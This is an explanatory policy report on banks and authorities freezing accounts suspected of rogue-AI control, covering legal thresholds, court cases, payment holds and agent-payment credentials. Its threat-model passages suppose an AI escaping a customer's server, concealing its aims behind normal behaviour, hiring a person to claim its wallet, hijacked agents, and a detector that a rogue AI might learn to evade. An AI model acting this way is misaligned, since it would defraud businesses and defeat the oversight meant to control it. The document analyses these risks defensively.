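A payment firm could justify a similar hold on a business that uses an agent, since customers might dispute what the agent sold them. The risk of card disputes fades after a few months, which gave the ombudsman a natural end date for the hold. A hold based on suspicion of rogue control would be harder to limit because the suspicion wouldn't fade by itself, so somebody would have to investigate or choose an end date.

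### An invented company loses its account for ten days

In an invented example, a company of six people arranges shipping for 60 small online shops. The company has $90,000 of its own in the bank. The shops pay in advance, and the company keeps their $240,000, about $4,000 per shop, in one stablecoin wallet. An AI agent books trucks, pays the truckers and buys euro futures, which are contracts that protect the company if its European bills become more expensive. The owner has told the agent to keep freight moving and lets it spend up to $25,000 a night without asking.

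At 2 a.m. on a Thursday, a large carrier cancels. The agent finds 40 truckers it has never used and starts paying them about $500 each. After 17 payments, the bank's software freezes the account on suspicion that a rogue AI controls it. The bank alerts the stablecoin's issuer and the futures exchange. The issuer blocks the wallet, and the exchange stops accepting the company's orders.

| When | What goes wrong | Cost |
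|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 23 truckers don't get paid and won't load; the company owes refunds for late deliveries | $3,000 |
| Friday | The company can't pay $24,000 in wages and the owner takes out an emergency loan | $1,000 |
| Monday | Software subscriptions fail, the agent stops and staff do its work by hand | $3,000 |
| Next Thursday | The company can't sell its futures while the euro falls | $6,600 |
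| By day ten | The shops can't reach their money and have to pay for shipping again | $9,000 |
| By day ten | Twelve shops leave for good | $36,000 |

The agent stops on Monday because the company pays for it from the frozen account. If the agent's provider also stores its records, the company may lose the best evidence of what the owner told the agent to do.

The futures were worth $220,000 and were meant to offset bills in euros. The shipments behind those bills are now canceled, so the company has a bet on the euro that it doesn't want and can't close. If the euro falls 3 percent, the company loses $6,600.

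The shops have done nothing suspicious, but the issuer blocked their money because it was in the same wallet. The amount blocked was nearly three times what the bank froze of the company's own money. Each shop spends $150 on making other arrangements. The twelve that leave would each have brought the company $250 a month, or $36,000 in total over a year.

The total comes to $58,600, nearly three times the $20,000 used in the earlier examples. But some of this loss is a gain to others, since another trader profits from the futures and a competitor takes on the twelve shops. If an authority left out those two losses, the harm would be $16,000. With a benefit of $1 million from a rightful freeze, the evidentiary threshold would then be about 1.6 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if the authority counted every loss.

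Compensation based on interest would be small. At the ombudsman's 8 percent annual rate, the company would receive about $197 for ten days without its $90,000, and nothing if the bank were entitled to hold the money for the first 120 days.

Most of the damage came after the first day. If the bank had phoned the owner on Thursday morning and released everything by noon, the cost would have been at most the $3,000 in refunds. If it had blocked only the agent, as the banks did in October, the staff could have come in at eight and paid the remaining truckers by hand. The wages would have gone out on Friday, and the shops would probably never have heard about it.

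## Legal standards of suspicion and remedies for wrongful freezes

No court is known to have ruled on a freeze aimed at a rogue AI, so lawyers would have to rely on cases about money laundering and terrorism. In those cases, it often takes little evidence to stop a payment, and the account owner rarely gets compensation if the suspicion was wrong.

### From suspicion to proof

British and American law use several thresholds, listed here from lowest to highest.

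| Threshold | What it requires | A power that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Someone thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of crime | A British bank holds a payment while it asks the authorities for consent |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious | A British court freezes an account |
| Probable cause | Facts that point to a fair probability of crime | An American judge issues a seizure warrant |
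| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | A British court orders forfeiture |

The lowest threshold for suspicion comes from a case about false wage claims. Mario Da Silva managed coffee bars at a London station and claimed pay for three people who did not work there. The money went into his wife's bank accounts, and a jury convicted her of helping him keep it while at least suspecting that he was involved in crime. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" was enough to count as suspicion.

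In *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but set a slightly higher standard for suspicion. A person must think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be firm or based on reasonable grounds. Da Silva's lawyer argued that Parliament can't have meant to punish baseless suspicion. The judges replied that another section of the same Act does refer to "reasonable grounds", so Parliament knew the difference between suspicion and suspicion on reasonable grounds.

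The judges were deciding when a person who helps a criminal is guilty, but their definition of suspicion also applies to banks. A bank that makes a payment while suspecting that the money comes from crime can commit an offense unless it first reports the payment and gets consent. A definition that makes banks easier to convict therefore also requires them to stop customers' payments sooner.

To get an account freezing order, the police or another agency must show a British court reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is meant for use in it. The order can generally last up to two years. To take the money permanently, the agency must prove the link to crime on the balance of probabilities.

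Courts mostly avoid attaching numbers to these thresholds. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed American federal judges, whose answers averaged roughly 30 percent for "reasonable suspicion" and 45 percent for probable cause. Individual judges disagreed widely, and the survey is old and does not cover British law. Still, it suggests that many judges would accept probable cause at less than even odds.

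Legal thresholds also don't vary with the harm an error would cause, although they should under the formula H/(H + B). A British bank applies the same test of suspicion to a $50 payment and a $50 million one. The law does roughly follow the formula in one respect, because a short hold requires less evidence than a long freeze, and a freeze requires less than forfeiture.

A more basic difficulty is that most of these powers target crime. In British law, "criminal property" is somebody's benefit from criminal conduct. If a rogue AI stole its money or tricked someone into sending it, a bank could use the existing rules. But if the AI earned the money by writing software for honest customers, the bank might have no legal ground for holding it as criminal property, even if the bank was quite sure that no principal controlled the account.

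### A customer who couldn't explain his own bank's suspicion

Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank in September 2006 to send about $28.8 million to another of his banks. HSBC refused and told him only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". It had reported him to the authorities and was waiting for their consent. Over the next six months it held up three more payments in the same way. Of the four payments, three arrived 13, nine and five days after Shah asked for them, and he canceled the other.

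These are short delays, but Shah claimed that they cost him more than $300 million. The canceled payment was $7,282.50 that he owed a former employee. Shah believed that the man, angry at not being paid, told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank then asked Shah to explain the investigations. He couldn't, because HSBC wouldn't tell him anything. He alleged that the central bank seized his assets. In June 2007 the British authorities told his lawyers that he had not been under criminal investigation.

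In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal applied the definition of suspicion from the wages case. Shah could not win by showing that the bank's suspicion was irrational, careless or wrong. But the bank had to prove that its staff had really been suspicious, and the court sent the case to trial on that point. It reasoned that a customer whose bank ignores his instructions has a strong claim on its face, and that suspicion is the bank's defense.

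Shah had also argued that a suspicion produced by a computer program doesn't count, because no human holds it. The Court of Appeal accepted that the law on this "may be less clear in theory" but thought it almost impossible that a bank would file a report without any human input. HSBC gave evidence that at least three employees had been suspicious of each payment.

That assumption is weaker now that software can read an alert, investigate it and write the report. If a bank's AI system stopped payments by a customer's AI agent and no employee had looked at the case, the customer could reasonably argue that nobody had suspected anything. The bank could defeat that argument by having an employee approve each hold, though an employee who approves hundreds a day may not have formed much of a suspicion about any of them.

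HSBC won the trial on every point after 27 days of hearings, according to the Money Laundering Bulletin's *Shah v HSBC ends in total legal victory*. The judge held that a bank's contract with its customer contains an unwritten term that lets the bank refuse a payment while it waits for consent, according to the LCCSA's summary, *(1) Jayesh Shah (2) Shaleetha Mahabeer v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). HSBC also didn't have to tell Shah about its reports, because doing so could have alerted him or somebody else to an investigation, according to Mondaq's *Shah v HSBC concludes in vindication for banks*.

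Shah was entitled to make the bank prove its suspicion, but this helped him little in practice. The employee who reported him had kept no formal record of his reasoning at the time, according to Mondaq's *Banks obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements*. More than five years later, the judge still believed the employee's account of that reasoning.

### American courts and freezes without a warrant

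American courts have sometimes required more than suspicion when the government orders a freeze. In February 2006 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, blocked about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, that said it raised money for humanitarian aid. The block, which OFAC imposed while it investigated possible support for Hamas, shut the charity down.

The charity then struggled to answer the accusation. OFAC didn't reply to its first letter for 13 months. When OFAC did send some documents, it didn't explain the specific charges. KindHearts tried to guess them and sent a 28-page reply with 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC said it had "misplaced".

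In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that the government's freeze on the charity's assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches and seizures. The government had argued that courts had never applied the amendment to economic sanctions and should defer to the president on foreign affairs. The judge answered that nobody had raised the issue in the cases the government cited, and that interfering with someone's possession of their property is a seizure even if they still own it. The judge reasoned that if holding a traveler's luggage for 90 minutes is a seizure, so is indefinitely freezing everything an organization has.

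OFAC therefore needed probable cause and a judge's prior approval, not just its own "reasonable suspicion." The judge allowed for an exception in emergencies, but he saw no sign that KindHearts had been about to move its money, and OFAC had been able to conduct a preliminary investigation before the block.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a similar result in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012). OFAC had blocked an Oregon charity's assets in February 2004 and given no reasons for seven months. The court held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant. OFAC objected that money can disappear while officials prepare the paperwork, but the court answered that in an emergency OFAC could freeze the assets first and then get a warrant.

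This two-step procedure would suit cases of suspected rogue AI fairly well. Software can empty a crypto wallet in seconds, so an agency would often have a good argument for freezing funds at once. The agency would then have to show a judge why it believed that the AI was rogue, which would test the evidence while the business could still recover.

The judges thought warrants would be a light burden partly because OFAC had listed very few organizations inside the United States. A sweep of accounts run by AI agents could require thousands of warrants. Getting them would be slow, but an agency that can't explain to a judge why it froze each account has probably frozen too many accounts.

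The Oregon charity won its argument about the warrant but lost its challenge to being listed. The Ninth Circuit found that OFAC had also violated due process by not giving timely reasons, because leaving the charity to guess the charges was not adequate notice. But the charity had to prove that the violation made a difference, and the judges concluded that OFAC would have listed it anyway because of its ties to a larger Saudi organization. They sent the warrant issue back to the lower court to decide what remedy, if any, was available.

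KindHearts' victory also came too late to save it. In May 2010 the judge ordered the government to show probable cause after the fact, a remedy he called "unusual and atypical", according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Treasury to show probable cause for charity asset freeze* (2010). The two sides settled in January 2012, without a final decision on whether KindHearts had supported Hamas. KindHearts agreed to dissolve, and the government agreed to take the charity off its lists and pay $330,000 in legal fees and expenses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*.

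These rulings have limits. Two earlier decisions by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that a block is not a seizure, and the Ninth Circuit confined its ruling to an American organization's first listing. Coin Center's *When does a sanction become a seizure?* points out that OFAC doesn't typically get warrants before it imposes sanctions. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it generally wouldn't help the shipping company if the bank and the stablecoin issuer had acted on their own suspicions. It might help if officials had pressed them to act.

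### Kadi and the duty to give reasons

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade on sanctions lists. The UN listed him in October 2001 at the request of the United States, and the European Union froze his funds in turn. He won a first case in 2008 because nobody had told him why he was listed. The European Commission then sent him the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list.

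Kadi challenged that decision too, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for him in July 2013. It held that the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and that the listed person doesn't have to disprove them. The reasons must be specific enough for the person to answer. If some of the evidence is secret, the judges can examine it, and the authority may be able to give the person a summary. The court can uphold a listing if at least one of the reasons for it is good enough.

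The judges then went through the allegations one at a time. They rejected as too vague the allegation that unnamed firms of Kadi's in Albania had funneled money to unnamed extremists. The other four were specific, but Kadi had answered them in detail, and the Commission had no evidence to rebut him because the UN had given it only the summary.

The Court of Justice of the European Union allows a listing to rest on suspicion, as long as the courts can check whether the suspicion is justified. In Kadi's case, one allegation was that in 1992 he had hired a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The judges thought this might have justified listing him in 2002, but that without supporting evidence it could not justify keeping him listed after 2008. This fits the earlier argument that a longer freeze needs better evidence.

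The 2013 ruling offers more protection in principle than Kadi himself received. It upheld a lower EU court's 2010 decision to annul his listing, but the UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after about 11 years.

### What success rates reveal about mistakes

The number of freezes that courts and reviewers overturn may not be a reliable count of false positives. Since 2010, an independent official, the UN Ombudsperson, has reviewed requests to leave the list that Kadi was on, and roughly two thirds of the petitions decided have ended in removal. In the EU's courts, Iranian banks and companies won many of their cases in the early 2010s, while most of the Russians who have sued since 2022 have lost.

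Neither record gives a true error rate, because the people who challenge a listing are not a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority freezes 1,000 accounts and 200 of those freezes are wrong, an error rate of 20 percent. If only 50 owners can afford to sue and 30 win, the success rate is 60 percent, three times the error rate. If lawyers were free and 500 owners sued, many of them with hopeless cases, 50 wins would give a success rate of 10 percent, half the error rate.

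Winning a challenge is also different from being innocent. Kadi won because the Commission couldn't support its allegations. A UN petitioner may be removed from the list because he has cut his ties to a terrorist group, even if the original listing was right. The Oregon charity showed that OFAC had broken the rules, but its listing stood. KindHearts settled, so its case would not appear in a count of judgments.

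The rate also depends on what the authority has to prove. The EU has widened several of its listing criteria, so that being a leading businessperson in Russia can be enough to be listed. A wide criterion is easy to defend in court. If a law let an agency freeze any account that an AI agent operates, the agency would only have to show that an agent operated the account, so it would hardly ever lose, even if every business whose account it froze was honest.

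An agency could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of frozen accounts, much as the Law Commission sampled banks' reports. The reviewers couldn't reliably identify rogue accounts either, but they could at least count the cases in which an owner came forward and explained the payments.

### What the owner gets while the freeze lasts, and afterwards

The main rules for freezes differ a good deal in how much they help the person whose money is stuck.

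| | Notice and reasons | Time limit | Living costs and legal fees | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bank hold | The bank may have to keep its report secret | 7 working days, then 31 days if the authorities refuse consent; courts can extend this | Payments from suspect money need consent | None if the bank really was suspicious |
| British account freezing order | The court can act without warning; the owner can ask it to change the order | Generally two years | The court can release money for these and for running a business | Only if no money is forfeited and the circumstances are exceptional |
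| US sanctions block | After the block, sometimes much later | None fixed | The owner needs a license | No automatic right |
| EU listing | The reasons must come with the listing or soon after | Regular review | National authorities can release money | Possible after a serious breach of the law |

The time limit probably matters most. Shah's longest delay was 13 days, and the British system forced the authorities to consent, refuse or go to court. OFAC faced no such deadline in the KindHearts case. In August 2007 it agreed to review which secret documents it could release, and it reported no progress until the charity sued 14 months later. Less than two weeks after that, the government's lawyers said the review could be finished within 30 days.

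An owner who can't use the frozen money may be unable to contest the freeze. For more than two years OFAC wouldn't let KindHearts pay lawyers from its own funds. After other litigation challenged this policy, OFAC allowed up to two lawyers $7,000 each for the administrative stage and another $7,000 each for trial. In March 2009 it released $27,040. The government eventually paid more than ten times that amount towards the charity's fees and expenses, which suggests the original allowance was far too small.

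A business has to pay for more than living costs and legal fees. A court could have prevented several of the invented shipping company's losses by letting it pay wages, truckers and software bills from the frozen account. A British court can make such an exception to an account freezing order, but the owner has to get a hearing before payday to pay wages on time.

Even people who win rarely get compensation. In 2014 an EU court awarded Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, €50,000 for the damage a wrongful listing did to its reputation, but nothing for lost business. Under the British rule on account freezing orders, if the police froze the shipping company's account on reasonable grounds and later found nothing wrong, the owner would have to show that the company's circumstances were exceptional to be compensated. Losing customers because of a freeze may be too common to qualify.

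Since 2015, British law has shielded banks and anyone else who reports suspected laundering in good faith from civil claims over the report. American sanctions law protects firms that block property in good faith to comply with the rules. These protections are fair to a bank that has no choice, because without them it would face punishment for making the payment and a lawsuit for stopping it. But if the bank is immune and the government doesn't pay compensation, the customer bears the whole cost of a freeze that others imposed by mistake.

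It would make sense for liability for a wrongful freeze to depend on who made the decision. When an agency orders a freeze, it should pay for its mistakes, since the bank can't refuse. When a bank freezes an account on its own judgment, immunity removes one of its few reasons to be careful. A law that gave banks immunity for every freeze on suspicion of AI control would encourage them to freeze too many accounts, as would heavy fines for missed cases.

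### Who can contest a freeze aimed at an AI

All these protections depend on someone coming forward to claim the money, as KindHearts and Kadi could each do in court. A rogue AI can't, because the law doesn't recognize it as a person. That may matter little when the account really is controlled by a rogue AI, but an authority has to decide whether an account has a principal before it knows whom to notify.

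Suppose an agency freezes a wallet because it believes an AI controls it and isn't acting for anyone. The agency knows of no owner to contact, so it publishes a notice. Three weeks later, a woman says the wallet is hers and the AI trades for her. If the agency treats her as the owner, she can see its reasons for the freeze and respond to them. If it suspects the AI hired her to make the claim, it may tell her she has no right to contest the freeze. The agency would then be using its accusation that the AI acts for no one to keep the only likely challenger out of court.

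A court could avoid this by letting anyone with a plausible claim to the money contest the freeze, and by waiting until the end of the case to decide who owns it. If nobody appeared, the court could appoint a lawyer to argue against the agency. Silence would be weak evidence that a rogue AI controls the money, because a human owner may have missed the notice, have too little in the wallet to justify a lawyer's fee, or not want to reveal how much crypto she has.

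Even an owner with a clear right to be heard would find it hard to disprove the accusation. She could show that she opened the account, set up the agent and gave it instructions, but the agency could reply that the agent stopped obeying her without her noticing. Logs of ordinary payments wouldn't disprove this, nor would any other record of good behavior, because a patient rogue AI would behave the same way while hiding its aims.

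The Kadi ruling helps owners contest a freeze because it requires the authority to prove something specific. The allegation "An AI appears to control this account" would be too vague to answer, and it would also be true of many lawful accounts. An agency could instead allege that an AI agent made 14 payments to a data center on March 3, after the owner had canceled its permission. The owner might reply that she canceled it on March 4, or that the data center was an approved supplier, and either side could produce records to support its claim.

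This burden of proof would let some rogue AIs keep their money, because an agency may have strong general reasons for concern but no specific payment to cite. But putting the burden on businesses would be much worse for honest ones, because almost none of them could prove that their agents were loyal. An emergency freeze like the one allowed in the Oregon case would be a reasonable compromise if the agency had to take specific allegations to a judge within a few days.

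Secrecy would make even specific allegations harder to answer. An agency may not want to reveal how its detector works, because a rogue AI could learn to evade it. American and European courts both allow some secret evidence. Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* notes that the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC may rely on classified information. An agency could usually keep the detector secret and still tell the owner which payments triggered it.

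### Bills that would stop AI systems from owning property

Some American legislators want to settle part of this in advance by stating that an AI can't be a legal person. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers. Anything associated with an AI system would belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse when the legislative session closes at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

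The ban on ownership would change less than it seems to, because AI systems already can't own property under American law, and a lawful agent spends its principal's money. A rogue AI could ignore the ban, because whoever holds the keys to a crypto wallet can spend what is in it.

The rule about who owns the property in the AI's place could matter more, because it would give a person or company a clear right to contest the freeze, even if the AI had set up the account without telling anyone. But several parties may be responsible for one system. If an agent escaped from a customer's server and earned $50,000, the customer, the company that trained the model and the firm that built the agent could all claim the money. They might also all disown it, since claiming it could mean admitting responsibility for whatever else the AI had done.

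A ban on AI ownership could also harm lawful users. An official might read it as permission to freeze any account that an AI operates, as though an account had no owner unless a human operated it. The shipping company's $90,000, for example, belonged to the company whether the owner or her agent paid the truckers. A legislature could prevent this misreading by adding a sentence saying that the use of an agent is not in itself a ground for suspicion.

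## Narrower freezes and proof of who stands behind an agent

A court can end a wrongful freeze, but often only after a business has missed a payroll or lost customers. Freezing less money for less time would do less harm when the suspicion is wrong. If a bank could quickly check who gave an agent its authority, it might not need to freeze the money at all. Banks and payment firms have begun to try both approaches, mostly against ordinary fraud.

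### Britain's four-day payment holds

Since October 30, 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for longer when they suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into making it. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day.

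The bank may use this time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, and decide whether to pay. It must pay once it knows that it should, so it cannot hold every suspect payment for the full four days. It must also tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the first business day after the order, unless doing so would be unlawful or the bank has come to suspect the customer too.

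The guidance says that an unusual payment only justifies asking questions, because many customers have good reasons for erratic payments. It also covers payment initiation services, which are apps that start payments from a customer's bank account. Banks should treat orders from these apps like orders from the customer, unless they have objective, documented reasons not to. A similar rule for AI agents would stop a bank from holding a payment merely because an agent had made it.

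If the delay causes the customer to owe interest or late fees, the bank must cover them, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The government wanted this liability to make banks use delays carefully, according to the official memorandum on Better Regulation.

The rule would work poorly against a rogue AI. It requires fraud by a "person" other than the payer, and the law doesn't recognize an AI as a person. If the AI had opened the account itself under a false name, the bank would suspect the payer, and the rule doesn't allow a delay for that reason. The rule also covers only sterling payments within the UK, so it doesn't apply to the stablecoins that many agents use.

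### What is known about how banks use holds

No public figures show how many payments British banks have delayed under the rule or how many of those were legitimate. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each delay. In 2024 it planned to gather data through its ordinary supervision before proposing a permanent system.

There is also little evidence for choosing four days. The Regulatory Policy Committee said in *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), its official review of the government's impact assessment, that the government could have discussed alternatives to the three extra days.

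The nearest evidence is Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which evaluated a different British rule, also from October 2024, that makes banks refund many victims of the same scams. Losses from these scams were about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower after the rule began. Banks had added holds, improved monitoring and issued more warnings, so nobody can tell how much of the drop the holds caused.

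One payment firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another held more payments at first, but said it became faster at resolving them and stopped fewer genuine ones. The firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on holds or false positives. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, which is mildly encouraging, though customers whose payments arrive two days late may not complain. The firms worried more about delays to businesses' payments, which can hold up wages, supplies or a property purchase.

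The evaluation also found that sending banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims, which is why banks want to stop a payment before it leaves. But criminals may respond to tighter controls by moving money another way. Losses from international scams, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics thinks the rule may have caused part of that increase but couldn't say how much.

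### A hold that needs more evidence to continue

A British bank needs the same suspicion for a one-day delay as for a four-day one. In a staged hold, the bank would have to release the money at fixed times unless it found new evidence. The invented example below shows how the required evidence could rise. It assumes that a rogue AI would take $1 million if the bank released the account.

| Stage of the hold | Harm during this stage if the account is lawful | Probability of rogue control needed |
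|---|---|---|
| First four hours | $100 | 0.01% |
| Rest of the first four days | $2,000 | 0.2% |
| Days 5 to 14 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Days 15 to 60 | $250,000 | 20% |

Each threshold comes from the formula H/(H + B), where H includes only future harm, because the bank can't undo harm the hold has already caused.

Suppose one account in 100,000 is rogue, and the bank's software raises an alert that is 100 times as common for rogue accounts as for lawful ones. An account that triggers the alert then has about a 0.1 percent chance of being rogue. That justifies holding its payments for four hours but not four days, so the bank phones the owner. If she answers and explains the payments, the bank releases them.

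If her phone number is disconnected, and disconnected numbers are five times as common among rogue accounts as among others, the probability rises to about 0.5 percent and the hold can continue. On day three the bank learns that the company named on the account doesn't exist. If nonexistent companies are 20 times as common among rogue accounts, the probability reaches about 9 percent. The bank can now hold the money until day 14, but it needs more evidence to go further.

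A company that doesn't exist is also likely to have a dead phone number, so the bank should not count those two findings as fully independent. The thresholds apply only if the inquiry would expose every real rogue AI. If it would expose only half of them, the hold prevents half as much loss on average and the first three thresholds roughly double.

### Pausing the agent instead of the account

A bank can also block less than the whole account. Holding only the suspect sum, as Thailand now does, protects a merchant who received one bad payment. When the bank suspects the agent itself, it could suspend the agent's access and let the human keep using the account. American banks did this in October 2026, but they suspended all outside agents at once.

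To pause one agent, the bank must be able to tell it apart from its owner. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted his own bank would notice they weren't him, according to American Banker. If an agent uses the owner's password, blocking that password locks out the owner too. Giving the agent its own login avoids this. Ward pointed out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

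A pause also works only if the human login belongs to a human. If a rogue AI opened the account with somebody's stolen identity, it controls both logins and can keep making payments. The bank would have to confirm that a real customer controls the human login, for instance by calling a number it had checked before the suspicion arose.

### Separate accounts with spending limits

On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents. An agent that trades gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. An agent that shops gets its own virtual card with a spending limit and can't see the customer's main card number. Customers can require approval for every purchase or only for those above a certain amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money on*. They can disconnect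 the agent with one tap.

Giving an agent a separate account reduces the harm from a wrongful freeze. The invented shipping company had $90,000 in the bank and let its agent spend $25,000 a night. If the agent's account had held only that $25,000, a freeze on it would have left $65,000 for wages and truckers. The freeze might have cost the company $3,000 in refunds instead of $58,600, if the company had also kept its customers' $240,000 out of the agent's reach.

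Like any spending limit, the separate account also reduces how much money a rightful freeze can save. If the agent can take at most $25,000, and that loss is the only danger, the threshold is 3,000/(3,000 + 25,000), or about 11 percent. The limit does little to cap losses, though, if the owner automatically refills the account whenever it runs low.

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears all the risk, and the company doesn't supervise or audit the agents. But if a payment looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which a bank that sees only payments can't do.

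It is too early to judge the results. Robinhood has about 27 million funded customers (Axios, *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card*, 2026), but it launched agent trading only as a test version, limited to stocks. Abhishek Fatehpuria, its product vice president, told Fortune (2026) that agents were still in a "nascent phase". The crypto exchange Coinbase opened accounts to agents soon afterwards.

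### How a signed mandate works

An agent credential is a verifiable record that ties an agent to its principal and to the limits of its authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures to create such records for individual purchases. The owner's phone signs a document with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this phone signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

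Suppose the owner of the shipping company wants her agent to buy pallets.

1. She allows it to buy 200 pallets for at most $2,000 by Friday, and her phone signs these terms. *Agents of Commerce*, an account of Google's original 2025 design, calls this an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a supplier that sells 200 pallets for $1,800. The supplier signs the exact order, which commits it to that price.
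3. If the owner is available, she approves the order. Her phone signs both the order and a payment mandate, as Vellum's *Google's AP2* describes. If she is asleep, the terms she signed earlier can stand in for her approval.
4. The companies that handle the payment check the signatures and whether the payment matches the order.
5. The owner and the supplier can use the mandates and receipts as evidence if they later disagree.

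The signed terms can also include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use a copy of the mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* simplifies the design to two linked records, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each has an open and a closed form, according to *AP2 Protocol Explained* by the payments company Eco. Roughly, the open form sets limits in advance and the closed form fixes one purchase. AP2 doesn't move money, so a card network, a bank or a stablecoin service can check the mandate and then make the payment as usual.

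A bank that saw the $1,800 payment at three in the morning could confirm within seconds that the owner had authorized this agent to make it. If the agent tried to pay $18,000, the payment wouldn't match the mandate, and the bank could refuse that one payment without freezing anything.

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents pay by card. Visa Intelligent Commerce gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number. The card's issuer can cancel the token without canceling the card. In June 2026 Visa agreed to build the scheme into OpenAI's models, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. The same week, Mastercard and 30 other companies released a service for purchases between pieces of software, such as an agent buying a web domain within a budget.

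### Adoption so far

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from launches and partner lists. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* reports that Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The partner list shows industry interest, but not how many payments carry a mandate.

Registering an agent can also mean little, as the many vague entries in the agent registry ERC-8004 show. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) finds no common standard for all the records a regulated firm would need, from the original instruction to proof of delivery. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is working on standards for agents.

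No known trial has tested whether credentials reduce wrongful freezes. A bank could run one fairly easily by giving credentials to a random half of the customers who use agents. It could then compare how often it held each group's payments and how long it took to release the legitimate ones.

### Authorized agents that no longer obey

Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant told American Banker's conference that a bank needs to confirm that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the human meant it to do what it did. A mandate can provide good evidence of the first three, but it helps establish what the human meant only as far as they wrote it down.

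Gong notes that an agent can be authorized but manipulated, or can follow a narrow rule and still do harm. A hijacker could make the shipping company's agent buy $1,000 worth of pallets for $2,000 from the hijacker's own shop, and every signature would be valid.

The mandate limits the damage even when the agent disobeys. The hijacker gets at most $2,000, and only by selling pallets. The record also shows which shop received the money, so a bank wouldn't need to prove that an agent is loyal before letting it spend a small sum on a specific purchase.

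This reply is convincing for a single agent but weaker if one AI controls many. An AI that ran the agents of 10,000 businesses could take $400 from each and collect $4 million without breaking any limit. Nobody could detect this from a single customer's records. A payment network might notice if the money ended up in the same few shops, and the agents' provider might notice the agents all behaving alike.

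### Agents without credentials

Once most agents have credentials, officials may wrongly start to treat the others as suspects. Even if almost every lawful agent had credentials, most agents without them could still be lawful. In the earlier example of a million accounts with ten rogue ones, suppose 99 percent of the lawful accounts have credentials and none of the rogue ones do. About 10,000 lawful accounts would still lack credentials, so only 0.1 percent of the accounts without them would be rogue. That is well below the 2 percent threshold for a freeze that costs $20,000 and prevents a $1 million loss.

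A rogue AI might also have a credential, because it could trick someone into signing a mandate or pay them to sign. Investigators would at least have a person to question, but this possibility would make a missing credential even weaker evidence that an agent is rogue.

Restricting what such agents can do is better than freezing their money. Gong proposes building limits into the agent's wallet that hold even if the agent misbehaves, such as spending caps, approved recipients and a way to revoke access. Software can check these simple rules. When the system is unsure about a harder question, such as whether a new supplier is suitable, a person decides.

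A bank could set tiered spending limits for agents. It might let an agent without credentials spend $200 a day, let one with a mandate spend up to the mandate's limit, and ask a human to approve anything above $10,000. An honest customer without a credential could still use the account, but less conveniently. The tiers would need regular review because a bank could keep outside agents away by setting the lowest limit near zero.

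### The cost to small firms and private people

Small businesses would probably find credentials harder to adopt than large ones would. AP2's software is free, but connecting it to a company's bank and suppliers costs about as much for a firm with ten payments a month as for one with 10,000. Banks could reduce the burden by including a basic credential with every business account.

Payment holds can also be harder on small customers. In Britain, larger businesses can agree with their bank that the four-day rule won't apply to them, but consumers, charities and the smallest firms can't. This makes some sense because these customers may need more protection from scams, but they also have less money to fall back on if a payment is late.

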